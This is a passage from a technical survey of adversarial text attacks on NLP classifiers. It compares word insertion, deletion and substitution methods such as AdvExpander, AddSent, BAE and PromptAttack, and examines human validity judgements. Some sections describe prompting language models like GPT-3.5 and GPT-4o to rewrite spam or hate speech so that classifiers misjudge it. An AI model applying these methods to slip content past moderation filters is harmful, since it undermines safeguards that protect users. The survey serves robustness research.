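Mixing substitution with insertion and removal worked better than substitution alone, by up to seven percentage points. But insertion and removal without substitution did worst on every measure in the table. Ni and colleagues recommend 60% substitution as a compromise between success and quality. The attack rarely removes words, so most of the mixture's benefit probably comes from insertion.

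### A word can fit and still be wrong

Garg and Ramakrishnan use "The food was good" to show that a fluent word can still change a sentence's meaning. If an attack replaces "good" with a blank, BERT may suggest "bad", which is just as grammatical and just as common in restaurant reviews.

A search can make this worse. MHA's formula, for example, gives a text a higher score for being fluent and for getting a wrong label from the victim model. If the original review is positive, "The food was bad" meets both criteria, because it is fluent and any good classifier will confidently call it negative. If nothing else limited the search, an ordinary negative review would be an ideal result.

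Something similar happened in MHA's inference tests, where the ban on sentiment and negation words did not apply. One premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed the hypothesis from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his home". The victim model's prediction changed from entailment to neutral, which was correct because the premise doesn't mention where he lives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with unrestricted replacement and suggest limiting how far a new word's meaning can be from the old one's, though such a limit would not help with insertion.

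Only two rules in these five attacks, BAE's antonym filter and MHA's list of forbidden words, target the words that determine the label, and both apply only to sentiment tasks. Otherwise, the attacks rely on fluency, similarity scores and limits on the number of edits. Human judges have found that a high similarity score does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

Fluency still matters because people can check readable text more easily, and because a classifier's mistake on readable text is more worrying than a mistake on gibberish. In their 2026 tests of text-scoring models, Tamber and colleagues found that gradient-guided replacements tended to produce nonsense, while replacements guided by a masked language model were much more readable and still succeeded.

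### Asking for a harmless edit

A large language model can follow written instructions, so an attacker can ask it directly for a harmless insertion or deletion. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) does this with an attack called PromptAttack. The attacker gives the victim model a text with its correct label and asks the model to write a version that it will misclassify.

PromptAttack has nine instructions for changing a sentence, including three for editing words. For deletion, the model is told to remove at most two words that "do not contribute to the meaning of the sentence". For insertion, it is told to add at most two "semantically neutral" words, and for substitution, to replace at most two words with synonyms. In one example, adding "simply" to "this just felt like it did" changed GPT-3.5's rating of a film review from negative to positive. The new word adds almost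 nothing to the complaint, so the gold label is still correct.

However, the model may not follow the request, which is for a sentence that keeps the original meaning but "should be classified as" something else. These requirements conflict because the easiest way to change the classification is to change the meaning. PromptAttack therefore filters the results by the share of words changed and by BERTScore, another automatic measure of similarity. If a text doesn't pass the filter, the attack returns the original.

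On one-sentence film reviews, PromptAttack fooled GPT-3.5 in 75.23% of cases, compared with 33.04% for an existing collection of adversarial texts. The PromptAttack figure includes other kinds of edits as well as insertions and deletions. In 2025, *From Insight to Exploit* tested PromptAttack on two newer models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and the attack almost never succeeded, even without its filters. The tasks were also different, including spam and hate speech, so the drop in success may not be due only to better models.

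Later attacks give language models more freedom. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) presents a method that makes changes across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, and refines them to balance misclassification against naturalness. The stronger of the two attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* divides the work among several language models. One generates an explanation of the victim model's answer, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the result's similarity to the original. If the attack fails, the process repeats for up to eight rounds. This attack fooled GPT-4o on about half of the spam text messages and nearly all of the hate speech.

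The simpler attack in the same paper leaves most of these decisions to a single model. When Llama-3-70B was used for every step, this attack beat the more elaborate one on spam, but inspection showed that many of its messages were only short fragments of the originals. Llama had still given them high similarity scores, so the paper recommends using GPT-4o to check similarity instead. A spam message that has lost its advertisement may no longer be spam, so a classifier could be right to let it through.

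## Can rules of grammar and task keep an edit safe?

A masked language model can suggest words that fit a gap, but a word that fits can still change the correct label. Another approach is to limit in advance where an attack may add text, which words it may remove, or what an added sentence may be about. A good restriction blocks edits that would change the correct label, but it usually blocks many harmless edits too, which leaves the attack with fewer ways to find a model's weaknesses.

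### Expanding phrases with modifiers

AdvExpander, the phrase-inserting attack from Shao and colleagues, uses grammar to decide where a phrase can go. A parser first splits each sentence into constituents, groups of words that work as a unit, such as "the girl" or "writes a song". Handwritten templates then identify the constituents that can take one of four kinds of modifier:

| Modifier | Example |
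|---|---|
| Adverb phrase | The girl writes a song very slowly |
| Prepositional phrase | The girl in the garden writes a song |
| Appositive | The girl, a keen singer, writes a song |
| Clause | The girl who lives next door writes a song |

The attack never gives a constituent two modifiers of the same kind, as in "the man in white behind the door".

AdvExpander records each option as an instruction ⟨c, t, P⟩, where c is the constituent, t is the kind of modifier, and P is the set of positions where the modifier should go. For "The girl" at the start of the first sentence, P is {(1, 2)}, which means the modifier goes after the second word of sentence 1. It then tries some insertions for each instruction and measures how vulnerable the victim model is to them. It keeps the three most promising instructions for a pair of sentences, or five for a film review.

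A separate model writes the modifiers. Shao and colleagues trained it on a large text collection, using the same templates to pick out modifiers that people had written. The model takes a constituent, a kind of modifier and a latent code (a list of random numbers) and turns them into a phrase. Changing the code can change the phrase, so the attack can search for a code that produces a harmful modifier.

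A small extra network learns which codes to choose. Its reward is

R = −log(P(Y | X′) + α)

where P(Y | X′) is the victim model's confidence in the gold label Y after the insertion, and α is a constant. If α is negligible, a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the reward from about 0.1 to 2.3. A penalty keeps the codes close to those that produce normal phrases. The attack doesn't retrain the phrase-writing model itself, because that could easily damage its grammar.

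AdvExpander makes at most 80 attempts per instruction and carries the five most promising texts to the next instruction. When an instruction produces texts that change the prediction, the attack stops and returns the most natural of them, as measured by the language model GPT-2.

The phrase-writing model takes only the constituent as input. This lets one model work on any dataset, but its phrases don't always suit the rest of the sentence. For example, "What's the best way to send mass emails despite higher fees?" is grammatical but an odd question.

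### The same modifier in both texts

A grammatical edit can still change the correct label, so AdvExpander has another rule for tasks that compare two texts. If the gold label is "entailment" or "paraphrase", it expands only constituents that appear in both texts, and adds the same modifier in both. For "The girl writes a song" and "The girl composes a song", it may expand "the girl" and "a song", but not the verb phrases, because they differ.

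Adding the same modifier to a constituent that both texts share usually preserves the relation between them, because that relation rarely depends on the constituent. If the first text entails the second whatever the shared constituent is, it still does after the modifier is added to both. For example, "The girl writes a song" entails "The girl composes a song" because anyone who writes a song also composes one. The entailment still holds if "the girl" becomes "the girl in the garden" in both sentences. Adding "in the garden" only to the second would break it, because the girl's location can't be inferred from the first.

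The rule also works for edits that change a text's meaning. Sun points out that adding "Professor" to "Michael Jordan" changes the subject from a basketball player to an academic. Two paraphrased questions about Michael Jordan would remain paraphrases if both gained the title, but not if only one did.

In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, two Quora questions ask about vehicle tools or accessories "that most people don't know about". BERT correctly classified them as paraphrases. AdvExpander added "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in both questions, and BERT's prediction changed to "non-paraphrase" with 70.7% confidence. The questions are still paraphrases, so the new prediction is wrong.

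The rule can fail when the added modifier changes a condition that two texts need in order to match. Suppose Ms Lopez is the mayor. Then "The mayor visited the school" and "Ms Lopez visited the school" describe the same event, and the rule allows the attack to add "in 1975" to both. If the town had a different mayor in 1975, the sentences no longer match.

### Contradictions that disappear

Shao and colleagues describe no such rule for pairs labelled "contradiction", "neutral" or "non-paraphrase", so AdvExpander appears to expand either text freely. Two texts that disagree often still disagree after a phrase is added to one of them. "The café is closed" contradicts both "The café is open" and "The café is fully open".

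Adding a time phrase to a hypothesis can change the correct label from contradiction to neutral. "The café is closed" contradicts "The café is open" but not "The café is open on weekdays", because the first sentence might describe a Sunday. In natural logic, making a hypothesis more specific normally preserves a contradiction, but "on weekdays" also changes the time the claim is about, from the present moment to weekdays in general.

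A phrase can also change which thing a sentence describes. "The café by the river is open" might refer to a second café, in which case both sentences can be true.

Neutral pairs have the opposite risk, because an added phrase may supply the missing information. "A woman plays a guitar" doesn't establish that "A woman entertains a crowd", but it comes much closer if the attack adds "to the delight of a crowd". Similarly, one of the two questions about mass emails is about how to send them "without being aggravating". Adding "without annoying people" to the other question would make the two near-paraphrases.

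As in other insertion attacks, the search will tend to favour such phrases, because a good model should change its prediction when they are added. Shao and colleagues asked people to check samples of question pairs and film reviews but not of inference pairs, so their results don't show how often insertions remove a contradiction.

For single texts, such as film reviews, AdvExpander checks only the grammar. It could expand "an ending" to "an ending without a single surprise", which adds a complaint. The reviews in the tests were hundreds of words long, so a few added phrases would seldom reverse the overall verdict. They would be more likely to do so in a one-sentence review.

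### What tests with substitutions miss

Shao and colleagues tested AdvExpander on SNLI (natural language inference), QQP (question pairs from Quora) and IMDB film reviews. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, with TextFooler for comparison. The certified model comes from earlier work on synonym replacement by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues.

| Dataset and victim model | No attack | AdvExpander | TextFooler |
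|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 90.7% | 27.2% | 4.4% |
| QQP, BERT | 91.3% | 44.2% | 38.1% |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.0% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| IMDB, ordinary convolutional network | 90.0% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| IMDB, certified model | 79.3% | 6.6% | 10.0% |

AdvExpander usually reduced accuracy less than TextFooler did, partly because it skips texts it finds no grammatical way to expand. When those texts are excluded, BERT's accuracy under attack was 6.2% on SNLI and 37.1% on QQP. If BERT was about as accurate on the skipped texts as on the whole test set, AdvExpander must have skipped roughly a quarter of the SNLI pairs and an eighth of the QQP pairs.

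Successful attacks lengthened the average QQP pair from about 24 words to 51 and added about 34 words to a film review. Length alone doesn't explain the errors, though, because BERT was 96.4% accurate on ordinary QQP pairs longer than the average expanded pair.

The certified model's low score doesn't contradict its certificate, which covers only replacements from fixed lists. TextFooler also cut its accuracy to 10.0%, probably by using synonyms outside those lists. The certified model withstood TextFooler better than the ordinary convolutional network did, but it did worse against AdvExpander. Training it to resist synonyms therefore gave it no visible advantage against added phrases, although the two models also differ in design.

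Combining attacks also suggests that insertion exposes different weaknesses than substitution does. TextFooler alone cut BERT's accuracy on QQP to 38.1%. Shao and colleagues also tested pairs of methods, counting an attack as successful if either method fooled the model. Adding BERT-Attack, another substitution method, lowered accuracy to 32.8%, while adding AdvExpander, an insertion method, lowered it to 23.8%. In most of their tests, the best combination paired AdvExpander with a substitution attack.

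A model called RE2 was then trained on SNLI with 80,000 extra adversarial examples. Examples from TextFooler raised its accuracy against AdvExpander only from 23.8% to 24.1%, and examples from AdvExpander raised its accuracy against TextFooler only from 2.9% to 3.1%. Training on both sets raised its accuracy to 30.8% against AdvExpander and 7.4% against TextFooler.

This lack of transfer is less striking because even training on AdvExpander's own examples raised accuracy against it by only 6.2 points, to 30.0%. The extra data was about 15% of the size of the original training set, and some of its labels were wrong if the edits had removed contradictions. The experiment also covered only one model and one dataset. Still, the 0.3-point improvement suggests that training a model to resist synonym substitutions does very little to help it resist added phrases. Developers who test a defence only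 with substitutions may therefore overestimate its protection against other edits.

### Removing only adverbs

Few attacks have comparable rules for deletion. Samanta and Mehta's early attack deletes a word only if it is an adverb and its contribution to the prediction is "considerably high". Otherwise, the attack looks for a word to insert or substitute. They chose adverbs because adverbs add emphasis and a sentence often remains grammatical without them.

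The rule works well for "The plot was really dull", because removing "really" leaves a complete sentence and a slightly milder complaint. But "never" and "hardly" are adverbs too, and removing "never" from "The service was never slow" reverses the review's meaning. The published steps make no exception for such words. The condition on contribution makes such removals more likely, because "never" will usually score much higher than "really".

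Samanta and Mehta's paper contains a real example of this kind of deletion. It comes from the attack by Liang and colleagues, which they recreated as best they could for comparison and ran on a negative film review. The review originally said that the film's separate stories "are never elevated into a meaningful whole". The altered version drops "never" and calls the whole "false" instead of "meaningful". The review is still clearly negative because it also calls the film plotless and overambitious, but a shorter review might not have stayed clearly negative after the same change.

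Their own attack didn't always follow the adverb rule. It turned "an interesting 2 hours" into "an 2 hours", which removes an adjective and breaks the grammar. In the same review, it also changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner", so the deletion was only one of several problems.

The attack cut a classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 74.53% to 32.55% when it used all three kinds of edit. Samanta and Mehta don't report how often it deleted a word or how many of its successes needed a deletion. The rule can't have allowed many deletions, since a sentence with two adverbs has at most two words to remove.

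A ban on removing negation words would make adverb removal safer but reduce that number further. It would also miss adverbs such as "too". Without "too", "The film was too long" may no longer be a complaint.

More recent research hasn't necessarily added such protection. *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) trains a neural network to predict which deletions from a review will deceive a classifier. The paper treats a successful deletion as a sign that the removed words were crucial to the classifier's decision, but a reader may need those same words to judge the review.

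### Phrases written by hand

Liang and colleagues relied on a person to choose safe words. Their method lists phrases that strongly suggest each class and marks the parts of a text that most affect the prediction. A person then writes an addition that contains some of those phrases without changing what the text is about.

Sometimes the added text is true. One text describes an album released by YG Entertainment. Using Wikipedia, the researchers added that YG Entertainment is "an entertainment company founded in 1996 in Seoul". The model's prediction changed from Album to Company, although the text still describes an album.

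When the researchers couldn't find a suitable fact, they made one up, avoiding claims that a reader could disprove online. In one example, they added to a description of a light aircraft that it had appeared in an American romantic film directed by Cameron Crowe, and the prediction changed from Means of Transportation to Film. The correct class stays the same because an aircraft that appears in a film is still an aircraft. But the text now contains a false statement, so the edit would fail any requirement to preserve meaning.

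A person can also add a negative word where it doesn't change a review's sentiment. One positive review calls *Spider-Man* better than any blockbuster "we had to endure last summer". Adding "boring" before "summer" changed the prediction to negative, even though the word criticises the previous summer, not the film. A rule against adding negative adjectives would have blocked this valid example.

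Their rule of deleting only inessential words left them few words to delete. Of the 26 altered texts they list, six relied on insertion alone and only one on deletion alone. Most of the others combined different edits.

The edits seem to have preserved the labels. Liang and colleagues gave 23 students ten original and ten altered texts each, and the students classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts correctly. They also found the changes hard to spot, correctly identifying only 12 of 594.

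The main drawback is that each text took about 15 minutes to write. At that rate, the 80,000 examples in Shao and colleagues' training experiment would take about 20,000 hours. The results also depend on the writer's skill, which makes it hard to compare two models fairly or repeat the test.

### Distracting sentences

Reading comprehension allows a more systematic rule. A question usually asks about one particular thing, so adding a sentence about something else shouldn't change the answer. Jia and Liang (2017) used this rule in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* to attack models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph.

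In one example, the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the correct answer is Prague. Their main method, AddSent, builds a misleading sentence in four steps:

1. It changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces some words with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881".
2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Chicago".
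3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules.
4. Five crowd workers correct the sentence independently, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The result is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". AddSent puts it at the end of the paragraph because a sentence in the middle could change what a later "he" or "it" refers to. If the workers approved several versions, the attack uses the one that produces the worst answer.

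Most attacks are designed to preserve the meaning of the words they edit. AddSent changes the question's meaning before turning it into a statement, because a statement with the same meaning would give the question a second answer. The resulting statement fools models that rely on matching words, even when those words refer to the wrong person or year.

Jia and Liang tested 16 models. They also ran a version that adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model. The scores measure how much each answer overlaps with the correct one.

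| | Original paragraph | Random approved sentence | Worst approved sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People's scores also fell, but the drop for the worst sentence is misleading because it counts an ordinary mistake on any of up to five versions. When people got an AddSent question wrong after answering the original correctly, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, the figure was 96.6%.

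The researchers also checked 100 of one model's failures by hand. Only one added sentence could count as answering the question, because the attack had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which was too close in meaning to make the sentence about something else.

These checks keep the correct answer unchanged more reliably than any automatic filter in AdvExpander or the attacks that use masked language models, but they don't make the paragraph natural. Liang and colleagues object that the added sentence tends not to fit the rest of the paragraph, and a remark about Tadakatsu is out of place in one about Tesla's education.

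The attack also always adds the same kind of sentence in the same position. A model that Jia and Liang retrained on uncorrected AddSent sentences scored 70.4 against the attack, up from 34.8. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. The strict rules that kept the examples valid also made them predictable, so training on them taught the model little about reading.

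The method doesn't transfer easily to sentiment analysis, where every sentence may affect the overall sentiment. A sentence about a different film might be safe to add to a review, but only if readers can tell that its praise or criticism doesn't apply to the film under review.

### Adding and removing punctuation

An attack can avoid having to choose safe words by editing only punctuation. Formento and colleagues' attack puts hyphens and apostrophes inside words. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film "without intent". Changing "without" to "withou't" was enough to make BERT rate the review positive, though people would still read it as criticism.

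Two reviewers labeled 100 of the altered texts and were correct 98% of the time. The edits are easy to see but hardly slow readers down. In a separate test with heavily altered words, the reviewers read 63 words a minute when the added characters were apostrophes and 7 when they were letters.

Even this rule has exceptions. Adding a hyphen to "The striker will resign" gives "The striker will re-sign", which means he is staying. The story is still about sport, but an inference label could change.

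The attack's larger limitation is that it tests only how a model handles altered words, and a developer can block it by removing all punctuation first. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 83.8% to 81.2%, and further training on text without punctuation reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The defence wouldn't help a model that misunderstands "whom I interviewed".

In *Punctuation-level Attack*, Wang, Du and colleagues edit the punctuation between words, inserting, deleting, replacing or moving only one mark per text. The table shows how often insertion and deletion fooled the language model RoBERTa on WANLI, a natural language inference dataset. Each row gives the share of texts for which at least one edited version fooled the model.

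| Edited versions tried per text | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.44% | 3.22% |
| 5 | 26.20% | 6.14% |
| 10 | 37.02% | 6.16% |
| 30 | 49.60% | 6.16% |
| All possible | 66.74% | 6.16% |

Deletion stops improving because it runs out of marks to delete. The average text had about three, compared with 1,161 possible insertions, so the gap in success doesn't show that deleting a mark is much less effective than inserting one. With a single attempt, insertion was less than three times as successful, even though the attack could choose the most promising insertion from over a thousand. Word deletion has the same shortage of options.

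Insertion succeeded most often on CoLA, a dataset that asks whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable. Trying every possible insertion fooled two models on 90.80% and 93.67% of the texts, but many of these successes are doubtful. In one example, inserting a comma to make "guilty, of murder" changes the model's prediction from acceptable to unacceptable, and the new prediction is correct if punctuation counts towards acceptability.

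Wang and colleagues argue that changing punctuation affects the correct label less than other edits do, but they report no human judgements of their altered texts. Their claim is plausible for topic classification but less so for inference, where a comma can turn "No guests complained" into "No, guests complained".

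## Do human judges find added and deleted words less valid than substitutions?

Human judges have not consistently found added words less valid than substitutions, and hardly anyone has asked them about deletions alone. In four papers on attacks that add words, people labeled texts edited by those attacks and texts edited by attacks that only or mainly replace words. The attack that added words kept the correct label less often in four of the eight comparisons and more often in the other four.

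The table shows how often the judges' labels matched the original ones.

| Attack that adds words | Texts rated | Judges per text | Unedited texts | Substitution attack | Attack that adds words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE, replacing and inserting | 100 reviews (first dataset) | 3 | 95.7% | 85.2% (BAE, replacing only) | 83.8% |
| | 100 reviews (second dataset) | 3 | 90.3% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| | 100 reviews (third dataset) | 3 | 93.3% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
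| CLARE | 300 news texts | 5 | 71% | 70.1% (TextFooler) | 68.0% |
| AdvExpander | 200 question pairs (QQP) | 3 | 85.0% | 71.5% (TextFooler) | 80.0% |
| | 200 film reviews (IMDB) | 3 | 88.0% | 84.0% (TextFooler) | 84.5% |
| VL-Attack | Inference pairs (MNLI)* | 3 | Not reported | 60% (HotFlip) | 77% |
| | Film reviews (IMDB)* | 3 | Not reported | 73% (HotFlip) | 85% |

*The sample was 100 texts, either in total or from each dataset.

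Only the BAE study compares one attack with and without insertion. Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original reviews with altered ones and asked three annotators for the sentiment of each. When BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, the annotators' accuracy on the three datasets was 1.4, 5.0 and 2.2 percentage points lower than with replacement alone. With 100 reviews per dataset, the standard error of each gap is roughly three to five points, so all three gaps could be due to chance. BAE with both insertion and replacement also did better than TextFooler, which only replaces words, on two of the three datasets.

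The CLARE result is even less clear. Li and colleagues chose news texts that both CLARE and TextFooler had attacked successfully, and asked crowd workers to assign each altered text to one of four topics. The scores for the two attacks differ by 2.1 points, and each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The workers matched the gold label on only 71% of the unedited texts, which Li and colleagues attribute to overlap between topics such as business and technology.

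The best result for insertion comes from AdvExpander, the only one of the four attacks that only inserts words. On question pairs, its examples kept the correct label 8.5 percentage points more often than TextFooler's, a difference of 17 pairs out of 200. Shao and colleagues attribute most of TextFooler's errors to poor synonyms, such as changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". On film reviews, the two attacks differed by one review.

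VL-Attack also did better than HotFlip. Guo and colleagues' three judges were native English speakers who did not know which attack had produced each text. But without a score for the unedited texts, we cannot tell how many of the remaining disagreements came from the edits.

### Why the comparisons don't isolate insertion

BAE's combined mode replaces a word and then inserts another beside it, so it makes two edits where the replacement mode makes one. Its lower scores could come from making more edits rather than from insertion. Garg and Ramakrishnan didn't have people rate the insertion-only mode, which could have tested this.

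The other three papers compare whole attacks, which differ in several ways. CLARE takes its words from a masked language model, while TextFooler uses near-synonyms. CLARE also changed only 6.1% of the words in the news texts, compared with 23.3% for TextFooler. Li and colleagues tested versions of CLARE that only replaced, only inserted or only merged words, but they measured those results automatically and asked people to rate only the full attack.

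AdvExpander's score on question pairs partly reflects its rule of adding the same phrase to both paraphrases. Nobody rated its inference examples, and its film reviews are a weak test of whether judges accept added words because they averaged about 257 words before the attack.

VL-Attack combines all three kinds of edit and needed fewer edits than HotFlip. On inference pairs, for example, it edited 7.3% of the tokens, while HotFlip edited 9.4%. Having more kinds of edit to choose from may have let it stop sooner, with less damage to the text. That would be an advantage of combining edits, but it doesn't make inserting a word safer than replacing one.

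The validity of deletions is even harder to assess. VL-Attack deletes words and CLARE's merges sometimes do, but neither paper rates those texts separately. The closest evidence is a human test by Feng and colleagues, but their shortened texts often had only one or two words left, so the test doesn't show how often removing a single word changes the correct label.

People can add words to a text without making it harder for readers to classify if they choose the words carefully. In the study by Liang and colleagues, students classified altered texts as accurately as the originals, and most of the alterations included handwritten insertions. The results for automatic attacks may therefore depend more on how an attack chooses words than on whether it inserts them.

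### Similarity scores favour added words

BAE's results also reveal a problem with automatic checks, which gave higher scores to attacks that did not preserve labels better. Adding insertion to replacement raised the average sentence similarity score for all 21 combinations of victim model and dataset that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. For BERT on Amazon reviews, for example, it rose from 0.77 to 0.83. But on the three datasets that people rated, they chose the correct label slightly less often when insertion was added, though that fall could be due to chance.

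The insertion-only mode scored highest of BAE's four modes, which Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute to it keeping every original word in order. The combined mode also replaces words, but its insertions may help it succeed with fewer replacements than replacement alone would need.

A simple similarity measure shows how this can happen. Suppose we represent each text by counting how often each word appears, and then take the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. For a text of n different words, one edit gives the following scores, provided that any new word is not already in the text:

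- Replacing a word: (n − 1) / n
- Deleting a word: √((n − 1) / n)
- Inserting a word: √(n / (n + 1))

Applied to the five-word review "The service was never slow", the measure gives the best score to the worst edit:

| Edited review | Correct label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The service was never sluggish | Positive | 0.80 |
| The service was slow | Negative | 0.89 |
| The service was never not slow | Negative | 0.91 |

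Unlike a word count, the Universal Sentence Encoder can represent "slow" and "sluggish" as similar. But if its scores also depend partly on shared words, insertions will pass a single threshold more easily than replacements. Researchers would then need to use human ratings to set a separate threshold for each kind of edit.

Asking people about similarity can cause the same problem. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. They recommend asking instead whether the changes preserve the original meaning.

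This may have affected one of CLARE's results. When Li and colleagues asked judges which altered text was closer in meaning to the original, 56.1% of responses favoured CLARE and 15.8% favoured TextFooler, although CLARE's texts kept the correct label no more often than TextFooler's. CLARE had left far more of the original words unchanged. Li and colleagues also told judges to ignore changes to names and numbers, so judges were not supposed to penalise an edit that changed a baseball game's location from Los Angeles to Milwaukee.

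### Substitutions often change the meaning too

Human ratings show that substitutions don't reliably preserve meaning, which makes insertion look less risky by comparison. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and Alzantot's genetic attack, using 100 successful examples of each attack on each dataset. Ten people rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved its meaning.

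TextFooler's average score was 3.28 and the genetic attack's was 2.70, both well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider acceptable. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". In another, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the negative word "hardly" as effectively as deleting it would.

An attack can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) gives examples from news stories. The attack PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a report that a scientist had analysed a politician's blood. TextFooler turned a "stricken parent firm" into a "bereaved parenting" corporation. Both substitutions are wrong, but a reader could probably still tell that the first story is about world politics and the second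 about business.

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters by requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the old and new texts. They also rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors.

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
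| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word-similarity filter blocked the most attacks. On Yelp, removing it raised the success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the whole-text filter raised it only to 22.9%. Insertion attacks can't use the word-similarity filter, so they can't easily match the safeguard it offers for substitutions. However, popular substitution attacks have often used lenient settings.

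The ratings are not very precise. In the first test, only about five of the ten judges, on average, gave the same answer about a text. Small panels may therefore give misleading results, and many earlier evaluations used them. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's original evaluation used two people and BAE's used three.

### The choice of words may matter more than the type of edit

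The large study by Dyrmishi and colleagues allows a comparison between nine attacks. They used the TextAttack library to attack sentiment classifiers, with texts of at most 50 words. In the part of the survey that tested labels, each of the 378 participants saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, which gives roughly 210 judgements per attack.

The participants also saw some altered texts beside their originals and rated how well each kept the original's meaning, from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

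| Attack | Edits | Readers who chose the gold label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Replace | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Replace | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Replace | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Faster Alzantot | Replace | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Replace | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Replace | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | Replace | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Replace | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Replace, insert, merge | 55.4% | 1.70 |
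| Unedited texts | None | 88.8% | Not applicable |

CLARE, the only attack in the study that inserts words, did very badly on a measure where guessing between the two possible labels would give 50%. But BAE did equally badly, and the library's ready-made version of BAE only replaces words. Since insertion can't explain BAE's result, it may not explain CLARE's either.

Both attacks also take their words from a masked language model, as does BERT-Attack, which scored 71.1%. TextFooler, IGA and Faster Alzantot use word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, and all scored above 84%. This suggests that choosing synonyms preserves the label better than choosing words that fit the context. The advantage of substitution may therefore come mainly from the use of synonyms, and a substitution attack that doesn't look for them can lose that advantage.

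The gap between the best and worst substitution attacks was 32 percentage points, far larger than any gap the BAE study found between replacement alone and replacement plus insertion. The number of altered words doesn't seem to explain the 32-point gap, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the edit and whether readers chose the gold label.

However, the results conflict with those of the original papers. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE's replacements preserved sentiment slightly better than TextFooler's, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues found them about 30 points worse. CLARE was almost level with TextFooler on news topics but 30 points behind on sentiment. The different tasks could explain the CLARE results, since replacing or adding a word changes a topic less easily than a sentiment. They can't explain the BAE results, because both studies used reviews.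 But those studies used different victim models and samples, and possibly different settings, so the scores depend on the experiment as well as the attack.

Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that people may react differently to insertion and deletion, since their study focused on replacement. The survey told participants that a computer-altered text was one in which a program had replaced some words. This shouldn't have affected the labels they chose, but it could have affected which texts they suspected. Participants judged 55.9% of CLARE's texts to be computer-altered, compared with 61.5% of TextFooler's, even though CLARE's texts were much more likely to have lost their label.

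### Language models as judges

Recent papers, such as *PivotAttack*, still rely heavily on automatic measures of similarity and grammar. Large language models can also assess a text when prompted with a question, as GPT-4o does in *LBA*. Using them could avoid the bias towards shared words, especially if the model had to label the edited text without seeing the original.

But a language model that compares two texts can make the same mistake as a similarity score, as Llama-3-70B did with the shortened spam messages in *From Insight to Exploit*. ChatGPT's favourable ratings of insertions in Zhang and colleagues' tests are also hard to interpret without human labels for the same texts.

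Using one language model to check an attack on another is also risky because both may make the same errors. If an inserted word causes the victim model to classify praise as criticism, a similar model used as the judge may do the same and reject a valid adversarial example. If both models are insensitive to "not", the judge may accept an edit that reversed the meaning.

Overall agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a model is a good judge. If 90% of the texts in a test are substitutions, a model could agree with people on 95% of those and only 50% of the rest, and still reach 90.5% agreement overall. Researchers would need to report agreement separately for substitutions, insertions and deletions, and for texts whose label had changed.

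### An experiment to compare the edits

A direct test would start with texts whose correct label people agree on. Researchers would make three versions of each text: one with a word replaced, one with a word inserted and one with a word deleted. They would make all the edits at or beside the same word and use the same masked language model to supply the new words. In a fourth version, they would replace the word with one from a synonym list, to separate the effect of replacing a word from the effect of using such a list.

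The researchers should not filter these versions by sentence similarity, because that could remove more substitutions than insertions. They could instead record the similarity scores and check later how well those scores predicted the human labels.

Different people would label each version without seeing the original, and could answer "unclear" if the edit had made the text ambiguous. Another group would compare the edited text with the original and say whether the edit had preserved the meaning. This would distinguish harmless additions, such as "underwater" in a film review, from additions that change the correct label.

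The test would need two samples: one of all the edited texts, and one of only those that changed the victim model's prediction. The second sample should contain more invalid examples, because a good model changes its prediction when the correct label changes. Suppose 10% of insertions and 2% of synonym replacements change the correct label. Suppose also that the model notices 90% of those changes, and that 5% of harmless edits fool it. For 1,000 edits of each kind, the results would be:

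| | Insertion | Synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|
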